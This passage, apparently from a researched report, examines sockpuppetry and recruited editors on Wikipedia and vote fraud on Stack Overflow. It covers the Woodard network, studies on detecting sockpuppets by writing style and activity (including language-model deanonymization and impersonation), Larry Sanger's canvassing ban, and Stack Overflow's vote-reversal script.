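### Who ran the accounts

The evidence of coordination is very strong, because the routine, the shared details and the sudden halt in March 2019 would be hard to explain if the people involved were strangers. It is less certain that one person did everything, since a small group following the same instructions could have left much the same traces.

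Grnrchst concluded that Woodard, or someone close to him, ran the network. Woodard had moved to Prague, and many of the logged-out edits came from there. Several of the photographs were close-ups that looked like selfies, and BarunH uploaded one taken in April 2020, during the Czech lockdown. Swmmng uploaded a portrait of Woodard's wife, the musician Sonja Vectomov, dated 21 September 2016. She had the same hair and clothes in a publicity picture for her record company from two days later.

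The photographs are good evidence that somebody in the network had access to Woodard's circle, but weaker evidence of who that was. The uploaders were not always truthful about where pictures came from. Judgtastic, for instance, claimed the copyright in a 1997 photograph by John Aes-Nihil, who had not given permission for the upload. An uploader who claimed to have taken a picture may therefore not have taken it, and a friend or relative with copies of the files could have uploaded them and made the same claim. A music company also called SWMMNG looked like another candidate, but its founder denied any involvement and had not previously heard of Woodard. The stewards didn't need to identify the owners to block the accounts.

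Grnrchst was reluctant to speculate about motive. Some commenters on Hacker News suggested that Woodard wanted to be caught, since the scandal brought him far more attention than articles in rare languages could. The switch to disposable accounts is evidence against this, because it made the campaign much harder to trace.

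## Experiments in detecting sockpuppets from writing and activity

Grnrchst exposed the Woodard network by going through hundreds of page histories, which few volunteers have time to do. Since 2013, researchers have tried to train programs to do some of this work from public comments and edits, without CheckUser data. Many of the programs rely on authorship attribution, which identifies a text's author from habits such as punctuation, sentence length and the use of common words. The programs could help an investigator decide which accounts to look at, but so far they make too many mistakes to justify a block.

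### Writing style on Wikipedia's discussion pages

Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, tested whether a program could detect sockpuppets from their writing, using 77 cases. Administrators had confirmed sockpuppetry in 41 and rejected it in 36. The researchers used comments from discussion pages because Wikipedia's articles have a uniform style. The puppetmaster -Inanna- and the sockpuppet Altau, for example, both left no space after full stops. The program measured 239 such features in each comment, including letter frequencies, "a" where "an" belongs, and the rate of function words such as "the" and "since". It was trained on the suspected puppetmaster's comments and then classified each of the other account's comments separately. The majority result decided the case.

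The program was right in 69% of cases. Of the accounts it labeled as sockpuppets, 68% were sockpuppets (its precision), and it caught 75% of the real sockpuppets (its recall). The F-measure, an average of precision and recall, was 0.72. That is only slightly better than the 0.69 a program would score by calling every account a sockpuppet, though such a program would have been right in only 53% of cases. Function words helped the most. In a test on 49 of the cases, adding the hour and weekday of each comment raised the F-measure from 0.69 to 0.72.

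Solorio and colleagues found investigators' remarks on four of the confirmed cases that the program missed. In two, the vote was tied and a coin flip went the wrong way. An administrator had called the third only "possible". The remarks on the fourth suggested a meatpuppet, which a program that compares writing ought to miss because a different person is doing the writing.

Solorio, Hasan and Mizan then enlarged the collection to 623 cases (*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, 2013). Administrators had confirmed 305 of these and denied 105. Innocent cases were scarce because people usually file a complaint only after seeing something suspicious, and most complaints are confirmed. The researchers therefore constructed another 213 innocent cases from pairs of editors who had commented on the same pages but had never been under investigation. The program now classified each pair of editors as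 the same person or different people. Its F-measure was 73%, compared with about 66% for calling every pair guilty.

The denied cases are the most useful part of this collection. Someone had already thought those accounts looked alike, so their owners are the people an investigator is most likely to block by mistake. The constructed pairs are probably easier to clear, but Solorio and colleagues reported one combined score for both kinds.

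### Activity in comment sections

Kumar and colleagues studied comment sections with nearly 2.9 million users and identified 3,656 sockpuppets among them. They tested a program on two tasks and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

The program scored 0.68 at classifying a single account as a sockpuppet or not, and 0.91 at identifying which of two other accounts had the same owner as a known sockpuppet.

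A single sockpuppet is hard to detect because sockpuppets generally differ little from ordinary users. Their sentences averaged 12.4 words, compared with 12.9 for ordinary users, and "I" made up 7.6% of their words, compared with 7.4%. When a program compares two accounts, it can also check what they did together. Pairs with the same owner had both posted in an average of 6.57 comment threads, compared with 0.33 for random pairs. Activity alone gave a score of 0.86 for matching accounts with the same owner, so wording and other users' reactions added little.

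The 0.91 is somewhat circular, though, because Kumar and colleagues picked their sockpuppets partly by looking for accounts that posted together. A program that looks for the same thing will do well on them. It would probably do much worse against someone who keeps their accounts apart, as the Woodard operator did after 2021. Still, it makes sense that finding a sockpuppet's partners is easier than finding the first sockpuppet.

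### Learning from one accused account

Puppetmasters differ in how they write, so a program that learns what sockpuppets have in common may learn little about the person under suspicion. Raszewski and De Kock therefore treated each investigation as a separate problem in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025). They collected 23,610 investigations from the English Wikipedia, many times more than Solorio and colleagues had.

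The researchers used edit summaries, the notes in which editors explain a change, and article titles as writing samples. The summaries averaged only 45 characters. For each edit by a confirmed sockpuppet, the researchers looked for two edits by other people to the same article, from the period when the sockpuppets were active. They picked random moments in that period and took the first suitable edit after each. Because the comparison edits came from the same articles and period, the program could not succeed just by learning, for example, that a group of sockpuppets edited articles about cricket in 2019.

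The researchers treated the account with the most edits in each group as the accused. The program trained on that account's edits, along with some innocent ones, and then had to pick out the edits of the group's other accounts. Earlier studies had often trained on a mixture of accounts from the same group, which gave the program examples of how the puppetmaster's style changes between accounts. An investigator with one suspect doesn't have those examples. Each case needed at least ten edits from the accused account and five from the others. These minimums and a limit on the balance of samples left 13,549 cases, with 12,194 for training and 1,355 for the final test. Throwaway accounts with only a few edits are therefore largely missing.

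In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from all the old cases pooled together and then adjusts to the new one. Meta-learning instead prepares a general model that is easy to adjust. Raszewski and De Kock used a method called Reptile, which repeats three steps:

1. Copy the general model.
2. Train the copy briefly on one old investigation.
3. Move the general model a fifth of the way towards the trained copy.

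The last step is θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ), where θ is the general model's internal numbers and θ′ is the copy's numbers after training. A number that is 1.0 in the general model and 1.5 in the copy becomes 1.1. After thousands of investigations, the general model is close to settings that fit many puppetmasters, so a few examples are enough to fit it to one of them. For each new case, the model makes at most ten passes through the training edits.

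During training, the model learns representations that put two edits by the same sockpuppet group close together and an edit by anyone else farther away. It isn't trained to group the innocent edits, since they come from many people with no style in common.

| Method | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.5% | 50.1% | 0.50 |
| Same model without earlier cases | 59.7% | 69.9% | 0.68 |
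| Ordinary pre-training | 51.5% | 74.8% | 0.63 |
| Meta-learning | 69.4% | 70.8% | 0.79 |
| Perfect on edits with a summary, guessing on blank ones | 95.4% | 81.7% | 0.97 |

Meta-learning raised precision by 10 percentage points over the model that had seen no earlier cases, and by 18 over the model with ordinary pre-training. Recall barely changed, so nearly all the benefit came from fewer false positives. The advantage held even in cases with 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits. The model with ordinary pre-training was less precise than the one with none, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a method based on writing style may need to adapt more to each author.

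The last row of the table is an upper limit. Almost a quarter of the edits had no summary, and sockpuppets had made 64% of those. In one investigation, the accounts usually left the summary blank, and the meta-learning model scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. In another, the accounts usually wrote only the name of the edited section, and the model scored 0.61. The model had learned the accounts' habits correctly in both cases, but too many innocent editors shared them. Raszewski and De Kock propose adding the text of the edits, which should vary much more than the summaries.

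### What the scores would mean in an investigation

The 69% precision depends on about a third of the test edits having come from sockpuppets. The published figures imply that the program wrongly flagged roughly 16 to 19% of the other edits. If only one edit in a hundred came from a sockpuppet, about 4% of the program's flags would be correct, so the program would be useless for patrolling the whole site.

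The odds are far better in an open investigation, since most complaints turn out to be justified. A suspect also usually has many edits, and a majority vote over them would cancel out random mistakes, but many mistakes won't be random. An innocent editor who never writes edit summaries will resemble a sockpuppet who doesn't either, however many edits the program examines.

The innocent people in the data are also unsuitable for this purpose, because they were chosen for editing the same article, not for having been falsely accused. Wikipedia doesn't archive cases of false accusation together. Accused people probably resemble the puppetmaster more closely than a random editor does, so the program would presumably flag more of them.

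Wikipedia's investigators rely heavily on similar behaviour to identify sockpuppets, so their confirmed cases probably over-represent puppetmasters who didn't change their habits. The 71% recall therefore applies only to edits by sockpuppets that were caught, and recall may be much lower for careful ones. Undetected sockpuppets can also end up among the innocent examples. Before 2025, Swmmng, the Woodard network's most prolific account, would have been labelled an ordinary editor in a collection like this, and flagging it would have counted as an error.

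Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their program cannot replace human investigators, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts for them to examine. They also warn that it might expose permitted second accounts, including those of people who would face persecution for their edits, and they built no safeguard against this.

### Comparing what accounts say

A program can compare the content of edits instead of their style. In *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues used a language model to represent the meaning of edits to pages connected with the Russo-Ukrainian war. They averaged the representations of each editor's edits and grouped 1,988 editors into 176 clusters. Most clusters reflected a page or topic and didn't separate legitimate editors from the rest.

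A few clusters contained linked sockpuppets. One had eight editors arguing over casualty details, four of whom were sockpuppets of the same user. But the researchers had tuned the method to group users with similar block records, then examined the clusters with the highest proportions of blocked users, so they were bound to find some striking examples. Someone looking for sockpuppets that nobody has blocked yet couldn't use block records this way.

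Content is more revealing when people write about many subjects. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, one year apart. Language models summarised the interests and personal details in each part, then tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the system matched about a third of the users. It could also decline to propose a match, which is useful when a wrong one would harm someone.

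The two parts came from one account whose owner had no reason to hide the link between them. Someone who runs a sockpuppet may reveal much less, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for real second accounts.

They also report that simpler versions of the system could still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one user in 10,000 had a match to find. This result is uncertain because the experiment was small. To be that precise when matches are so rare, the system can wrongly match only about one in a million of the users who have no match, and the experiment had about 5,000 such users, far too few to measure a rate that low. If the true rate of wrong matches were one in 10,000, the experiment could easily have missed it, and precision would be about 8%.

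### When a language model does the writing

Raszewski and De Kock did not test their program on sockpuppets that use language models, and left the question to future work. Experiments on other kinds of text suggest that writing style will become weaker evidence but not worthless.

Imitating a particular person's writing is fairly hard. Zeng and Nini (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of specific people. Six methods for checking authorship mostly rejected the imitations (*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*). The model used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, who repeated their favourite phrases. But they tested only simple prompting of one old model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites more strategic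 attacks that fooled such methods up to 78% of the time when imitating an author and up to 92% when disguising one.

A puppetmaster usually needs only to disguise their own writing style, not to imitate a particular person's. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that disguise generally removes more of an author's traces than imitation does. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), however, rewriting made some authors much harder to recognise and others only slightly harder.

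Newer models are also much better at recognising people from their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model must have recognised them from what it knew of them elsewhere. It might also recognise a well-known editor behind a new account, although the study did not test second accounts.

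The ability to identify people from their writing depends heavily on how much they have published. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, but only 2% for people with none. It also did better on longer texts, identifying who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A typical Wikipedia edit summary is under 30 words.

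Desai and colleagues also had a model rewrite texts to hide their authors' styles. Author recognition fell from about 41% to 15% on another set of private reviews. On Reddit comments, one model's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%, because some people could still be identified from the content. When an AI detector classed a review as AI-generated, the models named its human author at most 4% of the time. The models are very good at recognising AI text, however. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. But knowing that a machine wrote two comments doesn't show that one person posted them, because honest users have the same tools.

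A model that can recognise a writer may also be able to imitate that writer convincingly. Given only a username and a community, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users. For 45% of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it was imitating. Someone could use such imitations to make an innocent editor look like a puppetmaster.

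## Larry Sanger's ban and the problem of recruited real people

CheckUser and comparisons of writing style help investigators find out whether two accounts have the same owner. They are not much use against a brigade of real people, because each recruit has a separate device, internet address and way of writing. A checkuser could correctly report that the accounts were "unrelated" even if the discussion was rigged. Investigators therefore have to rely on what the recruiter said and how the recruits behaved.

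In June 2026, Wikipedia editors banned Larry Sanger, who had founded the site with Jimmy Wales in 2001. They accused him of breaking its rules on recruitment by canvassing his roughly 90,000 followers on X.

### What the rules forbid

Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy prohibits recruiting people, on the site or elsewhere, to influence its decisions. A newcomer who behaves like another user in the same dispute, and seems to have joined only to do so, may receive the same penalty as that user. But the policy advises editors not to call anyone a meatpuppet, because the accusation tends to inflame disputes.

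Wikipedia's canvassing guideline is wider, because it also covers invitations to people who already edit. It allows people to tell others about a discussion, but a notice is inappropriate if it breaks any of four conditions. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the post that got Sanger into trouble.

| | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Sanger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limited posting | Mass posting | One post, to about 90,000 people |
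| Message | Neutral | Biased | Fairly neutral |
| Audience | Nonpartisan | Partisan | Followers of a prominent critic of Wikipedia |
| Transparency | Open | Secret | Public, with a link to the discussion |

Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, defends the rule in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). Gustafson argues that an outside invitation reaches a selected group and escapes oversight, because editors can examine one another's public contributions for bias but not a conversation on another site.

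### The post and the ban

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and spent much of the next two decades criticising it, lately for what he sees as left-wing bias. He returned in autumn 2025, and on 19 June 2026 he asked the community to approve "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" (a WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on some part of the site). The project's goals included widening the range of sources that editors may use.

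That day he told his followers on X that Wikipedians were debating the proposal, linked to the debate, and added, "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor." When someone asked whether it was still possible to join, Sanger replied that answering might get him blocked, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, told the outlet that they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier. Editors also objected to an Indian podcast interview in which Sanger had urged people who wanted to challenge what he considers anti-Hindu bias to join the site and his project and "learn how to play the game".

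An editor reported Sanger to the administrators' noticeboard, where a long discussion followed. The administrator ScottishFinnishRadish closed it on 22 June with a statement that *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The administrator found a clear consensus to ban Sanger because he had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to help build the encyclopedia. Some participants had wanted a milder penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but too few supported it.

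The closer also noted that many editors worried Sanger's actions amounted to calls for "outing". Wikipedia's harassment policy treats posting another editor's real name, employer or other personal details as harassment unless that editor has already disclosed them on the site. Sanger had campaigned for powerful editors to reveal their identities. One commenter pointed out that repressive governments have jailed editors whose identities became known. Still, proposing that administrators be required to identify themselves is different from publishing their names, and the closer described outing as a concern, not as something the discussion had established.

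### Sanger's defence and the editors who objected

Sanger denies both canvassing and outing. In The Jewish Chronicle's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (2026), he says he recruited members for his project, which he believes the rules allow, and kept his followers informed. He says he never asked them to take his side or even weigh in. He thinks certain high-ranking editors should have to disclose their identities but that nobody should expose them.

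Sanger is right that the post did not tell anybody how to vote. But under the guideline, a neutral message to a partisan audience can still be canvassing, so the finding seems reasonable. The finding does not cover the invitation's effect, and the closing statement does not report how many followers took part or whether they changed the debate.

The charge that Sanger was not there to build an encyclopedia is vaguer. Dariusz Jemielniak, a former Wikimedia Foundation trustee, supports it in DT Next's *Editing ban*, a reprint of a New York Times story, saying that Sanger "wasn't editing, he just started to boss around". Sanger replies in Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026) that editing too few articles hardly deserves a ban. He believes he was really banned for disagreeing with the site's outlook.

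Sanger also called the process a "kangaroo court", with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. The process did go wrong in at least one respect, because an administrator banned him before the discussion had been open for 72 hours, the minimum for discussing a possible ban. The ban was then lifted for about ten hours, until the 72 hours had passed, and a second administrator reinstated it.

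The editor Randy Kryn thought the penalty was excessive. In a comment on Bri and colleagues' report, Kryn argued that an administrator could have ended the matter early with a reprimand and a short ban, and that editors had punished Sanger for what they feared he might do. Kryn also complained that once someone had suggested an indefinite ban, exaggerated claims drove the comments that followed. If so, the participants did not decide separately, and their number overstates the ban's independent support. Other editors disputed this account. One replied that they had voted for the ban rather than just a warning because Sanger was making credible threats to endanger individual editors.

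### What the signs of recruitment leave open

A public appeal like Sanger's is the clearest sign of recruitment because anyone can read it and check when it appeared. But it doesn't show who came because of it. Someone who supports the proposal an hour later may have found the debate on Wikipedia itself, and some people who followed the link may have come to oppose the proposal.

Investigators can also look for a surge of new or dormant accounts. If a debate of this kind normally attracts two newcomers and this one attracts twenty, something has probably brought in about eighteen of them. But investigators can't tell from the surge which eighteen, or whether they came because of the appeal or a newspaper story. A dormant account may become active because a former editor's old interest is in the news, or because someone has bought the account. In Wikipedia's request for comment *Extended confirmed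 definition* (2025), the checkuser RoySmith quoted an advertisement from a person who wanted to buy an aged account with a good editing history.

An account that takes part in only one dispute looks suspicious, but it may belong to a new editor who started with a controversy they care about. One established editor in the same discussion checked their first 500 edits and found that they had edited restricted, contentious topics more often then than they do now.

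Near-identical arguments are also weak evidence of recruitment. At least six experienced editors in that discussion opposed the proposal because of the 90-day limit on CheckUser data, some in a single sentence. They had read one another's comments and agreed. Followers of the same commentator may likewise repeat the same points because they agree with them, without anybody having asked them to vote.

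Combining these signs helps only a little, because one popular news story could bring in many newcomers who edit nothing else and all repeat its arguments.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting votes

Wikipedia's main defence is that the person who closes a discussion should judge the arguments by the site's policies, which doesn't require identifying recruits. Thirty newcomers who make the same unsupported point have therefore contributed one weak argument. Editors may also note beside a comment that its author has made few or no other edits. Another rule lets the community treat several indistinguishable users as one, so a closer can discount a group without proving who is behind it.

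This works best when sources or policies can settle the question. If thirty recruits insist that a battle took place in 1947 and one editor produces three good histories that date it to 1948, the closer can easily decide on 1948. Whether to approve a new club of editors depends much more on preference, so the closer will find it harder to ignore how many people want it.

Closers also have to judge how widely people agree, so they still do some counting. The statement on Sanger's ban, for example, reports general agreement on some points and significant concern on another, but does not explain why the arguments for a ban were better than those against it. That may be fine when the result is lopsided, but it makes Sanger's complaint about a mob harder to answer.

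### The 500-edit, 30-day rule

Wikipedia keeps new accounts out of some disputes. An account becomes "extended confirmed" automatically once it has 500 edits and is at least 30 days old. According to Wikipedia's request for comment *Extended confirmed protection policy* (2016), the site introduced extended confirmed protection mainly to enforce Arbitration Committee decisions that barred less experienced editors from certain topics. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that a discussion among 74 people, closed on 4 August 2026, kept both thresholds but decided to count the 30 days from a user's first edit instead of the account's creation. Registering an account in advance and leaving it unused would therefore gain nothing, though a single early edit would be enough to start the 30 days.

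Administrators can apply the rule to individual pages, and in May 2025 it covered about 7,800 articles. The Arbitration Committee can also apply it to a whole topic. Newcomers may then use an article's discussion page only to request specific edits, according to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard.

The rule is effective against a sudden crowd, because somebody who opens an account on Friday in response to an appeal can't qualify by Monday, whether they are a sockpuppet, a recruit or an honest newcomer. It is less effective against people willing to wait. The 2025 request for comment considered raising the waiting period to 90 days, but most participants opposed this, many because they thought determined sockpuppets would wait that long.

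The figures in that discussion also show why administrators shouldn't block accounts merely for qualifying quickly. Just over a third of the accounts that qualified within their first month were later blocked, compared with about 13% of all qualifying accounts. Blocking every account that qualified that fast would therefore be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and would miss about 90% of the blocked accounts, which took longer to qualify.

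### When the accused are established editors

The thresholds don't prevent coordination among people who passed them years ago. Critics of Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and Palestine have alleged such coordination, most prominently in a Pirate Wires article about a group of some 40 editors. In early 2025 the Arbitration Committee finished a long case on the topic. It barred eight editors from the subject, six from the pro-Palestinian side and two from the pro-Israel side, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The committee barred them for misconduct such as repeatedly undoing other people's edits, insulting other editors and misrepresenting sources, so the decision doesn't confirm the alleged coordination.

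The committee has acted on coordination when it had evidence from outside Wikipedia. In January 2024 it announced on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard that one or more banned editors had been recruiting people to discussions and asking others to make edits for them, to promote a pro-Israel view. The Jerusalem Post reported that in December 2024 the committee banned two editors and restricted three others after attempts at canvassing. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the committee banned another two in April 2025 for off-site misconduct, after reviewing a 244-page dossier on a pro-Palestinian group's Discord channel. The article's publisher had itself made the dossier public. Editors with the same views and interests often edit the same pages without coordinating, so messages between them can reveal an arrangement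 that their edits can't.

The 2025 case also produced a remedy that doesn't require proof of an arrangement. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) describes a "balanced editing" restriction, under which no more than a third of an editor's edits to articles, drafts and their discussion pages in any 30-day period may be in the restricted topic area. Administrators can impose it on someone who has broken no other rule. It limits how much one committed person can edit in the topic area, but it would limit a specialist in the region's history just as much.

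### Newcomers who are right

All these protections also exclude or discount people with something useful to add. A historian who opens an account to correct an article on a 1948 battle may request the correction, but can't join the debate over what to call the battle. Wikipedia's *Understanding the extended confirmed restriction* advises newcomers to act as if the restricted material were invisible and work on something else. Among accounts that qualified, the median took about a year, and the historian may well have lost interest by then.

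One editor in the 2025 discussion, AlphaBetaGamma, said they would have given up as a newcomer if they had faced a 90-day wait. Another, JPxG, argued that the high share of sockpuppets among accounts that qualified quickly showed that the barrier was already too high, because it mostly let through people who had prior experience or were paid to edit. But Sean.hoyland, who had analysed editing on the Israel-Palestine topic, found no sign that the restriction had reduced either the number of good-faith editors or the amount of sockpuppetry there. Sean.hoyland thought its clear benefit was keeping disruptive comments off discussion pages. Counts of active editors can't measure how many accurate corrections those pages lost as a result.

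## How Stack Overflow detects and reverses fraudulent votes

Stack Overflow's software adds up all the votes on each post, whereas an editor who closes a Wikipedia debate can discount thirty identical comments. The company that runs Stack Overflow therefore has to find fraudulent votes and subtract them. It has used a daily script for this since December 2008. The script handles blatant cases, but some patient offenders have escaped it until employees checked their votes by hand.

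### What a vote is worth

An upvote on an answer earns its author ten points of reputation, and a downvote removes two. Votes also affect how easily people find a post, since one with a low score doesn't stand out in search results. In an analysis of its own voting data, Stack Overflow (2009) describes reputation as a very rough measure of how much the community trusts someone, not of skill.

Reputation also gives users privileges. A user ordinarily needs 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, and users at the highest levels get many of the moderators' tools. Programmers also care about their scores because colleagues and employers may treat a high score as a sign of expertise.

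Even a few fraudulent votes can benefit a user. In early 2009, most users had fewer than 100 points, so ten upvotes from friends would have put a newcomer ahead of them.

### Serial votes, sockpuppet votes and rings

Some serial voters admire an author and upvote everything that person has written. Others have lost an argument and downvote the winner's posts in revenge. In both cases, the voting record is good evidence by itself, because too many of one account's votes went to one author.

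Sockpuppet votes are harder to spot, because an investigator first has to link the accounts. The accounts in a voting ring may have no such link, and the best clue is that members repeatedly return one another's votes. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) quotes a user who described many students from a single university opening dozens of accounts, posting terrible questions, answering them from other accounts with mostly plagiarised text, and voting for the results. This was a voting ring that probably also contained sockpuppets.

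Mazloomzadeh and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the boards where users discuss how the site works, and sorted the complaints into six types. These included revenge downvoting, trivial edits made to earn two reputation points each, and rigged bounties, in which a user offers reputation for a good answer and then awards it to a friend. Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so this doesn't show that rings are the most common abuse. The later journal version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, lists four types.

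### The daily script and what it undoes

In March 2009, after users emailed reports of further voting problems, Stack Overflow announced two additions to the script. It could now detect sockpuppet accounts automatically, and the company would delete those that existed to vote and would cancel their votes. The script also applied a more detailed statistical analysis and cancelled votes whose pattern was too far from the norm. The company promised not to ban or penalise anybody, but said that if people kept trying, it would undo their votes every day.

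Later help text, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reproduce, describes much the same process. The script cancels votes when one account votes continually on many of one person's posts within a short period, and staff can cancel votes by hand after an investigation. The posts' author then regains points lost to the downvotes, or loses points gained from the upvotes, and sees an entry labelled "voting corrected". One user lost 1,820 points this way in a day.

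A different entry, "User was removed", appears when the site deletes an account that had voted for the author. The votes normally disappear with the account. If the account had cast many votes, the site delays the deletion while staff consider whether to keep them.

The promise not to penalise anyone did not last. In 2016 the moderator Brad Larson told a user that he had deleted their account for joining a ring that upvoted poor or incorrect posts. The user had contributed little besides votes. Their friends had contributed more, so they kept their accounts but received strong warnings, and employees cancelled their votes. Moderators can also suspend people who misuse votes.

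Stack Overflow can cancel votes without proving a bad motive. Staff of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, once confirmed that a software fault had let people vote more than once on the same post since the site's first day. Stack Overflow had about 13,000 duplicate votes, spread so widely among users that nearly all must have been accidents. Staff cancelled them anyway, added a daily clean-up, and warned that they would treat deliberate use of the fault like other voting fraud. They could cancel the votes years later because the database stores each one separately. It is harder to remove the effect of one piece of feedback from a trained AI model.

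The company has disclosed what kinds of voting pattern lead it to cancel votes, but not the exact limits. In 2009 it explained that it didn't want users "optimizing around" its checks. As with Wikipedia's suggested investigations, this secrecy prevents outsiders from working out how many legitimate votes the script cancels. They could attempt a similar check on Community Notes, which publishes its code and ratings.

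### A simple test for concentrated votes

A simple statistical test can show the difficulties that any such script faces. The one below is an illustration and not the site's formula.

Suppose a voter has cast 40 votes on answers about one programming language, and one author normally receives 5% of the votes in that subject. A voter who ignored names would give this author about 2 votes. The Poisson formula is a standard way to calculate how likely a count is to stray from its average by chance. Here, it gives the probability of exactly *k* votes as e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The probability of 8 or more votes is about 1.1 in a thousand, and the probability of 12 or more is about 1.4 in a million.

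The strength of both results as evidence depends on how many voters the site has. Among 100,000 innocent voters like this one, about 110 would give the author 8 or more votes by chance. The expected number giving 12 or more is 0.14, so there would probably be none. A script that acted at 8 votes would wrongly cancel the votes of over a hundred people. Waiting for 12 would nearly eliminate these mistakes, but the script would miss anyone who cast 10 votes out of spite.

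Checking more authors also produces more false alarms. If 20 authors each receive 5% of the votes and the script compares every voter with all of them, the expected number of false alarms rises to about 2,200 at 8 votes and nearly 3 at 12.

### Fans and small sites

The calculation assumes that innocent voters don't care who wrote an answer, which is often untrue. Suppose one voter in a thousand is a fan who finds this author so helpful that they give the author a quarter of their votes. A fan would give the author 10 votes on average, with about a 30% chance of giving 12 or more. Among 100,000 voters there would be 100 fans, and the stricter test would flag about 30 of them. Nearly all its false alarms would therefore be honest fans, whom the formula misses because it only accounts for chance.

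One example in the site's help text is a fan who finds a great answer and then upvotes all of the author's other posts. The site cancels such votes whatever the motive. This makes some sense, because each vote should be a judgment of one post, and a fan may be repeating a single judgment of the author. But it is unfair to someone who has read every post and liked each one. A graduate student on the network's physics site was surprised by the rule and asked whether reading through other students' questions and upvoting the good ones was still allowed.

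On a small site, a subject may have only four active authors, each normally receiving 25% of the votes. A script that assumed a 5% share would flag about 30% of innocent voters for any one of these authors. Raising the assumed share to 25% would remove most of these false alarms, but the script would then detect a voter who favoured a friend only if their votes were extremely lopsided.

On a new site, nobody knows yet what shares are normal. When a user of one new Stack Exchange site asked whether the script was running, they were told that it was, but that there were too few votes for it to find anything meaningful. With so few people voting, all of the voters looked like sockpuppets of one another.

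### What moderators can see

The moderators are volunteers, and the site deliberately doesn't show them who cast each vote. They can look for suspicious patterns between accounts, but they have to ask an employee to cancel votes. Hiding voters' identities protects their privacy but makes moderators less useful when a pattern is faint.

MDMarra (2014), a user of the network's site for system administrators, ran into this limit. The script had reversed a batch of downvotes on MDMarra's questions overnight, but it left a smaller batch that soon followed on some of their most popular answers. MDMarra concluded that a persistent person could get around the script. One moderator checked and found that the later votes hadn't come from the original voter. Another explained that the moderators' tool identifies a voter only after a minimum number of votes, so it couldn't show who had cast these or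 even whether they came from one person. The second moderator thought a sockpuppet was possible, though its owner would first have had to earn 125 points with it.

### The complaint about slow targeting

Users have repeatedly complained that the script misses people who downvote someone's posts slowly. *What is the Solution to CAREFUL Serial Down-voting?*, a post on the network's mathematics site, argues that a careful person can evade any script that uses a fixed threshold.

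Moderators have replied to such complaints that people who write a lot in a few subjects will meet the same voters repeatedly, and some of those voters will downvote them several times by chance or from simple disagreement. They also said that people readily see patterns in noise, and that votes that seem to come from one enemy often come from several strangers. They described the existing script as conservative but said it still sometimes makes mistakes. They thought a more sensitive script would make many more, and that employees should judge the rare difficult cases.

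One of these complaints, in 2014, turned out to be justified. Employees had already reviewed the case and found no strong pattern. After the complainant posted a detailed list of the downvotes, an employee looked again, found a pattern, cancelled the votes and warned the voters. The complainant reported 40 downvotes from more than one user. One of the voters, an otherwise active contributor with over 10,000 points, had already served a suspension for targeting the same person.

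The moderators were right that such a case needs human judgment, but human judgment also failed the first time. The complainant succeeded by being unusually persistent. Others presumably give up, so the number of proven cases is a poor measure of how common slow targeting is.

Volunteers have also found upvoting that the script missed. Each week, one user queried the site's public data, checked the results by hand, and sent moderators 50 to 90 reports of suspected serial upvoting from Stack Overflow alone. The moderators had accepted all of them as helpful. The user avoided describing the method on public discussion boards, for the same reason the company keeps its limits secret.

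### Looking for rings without voters' names

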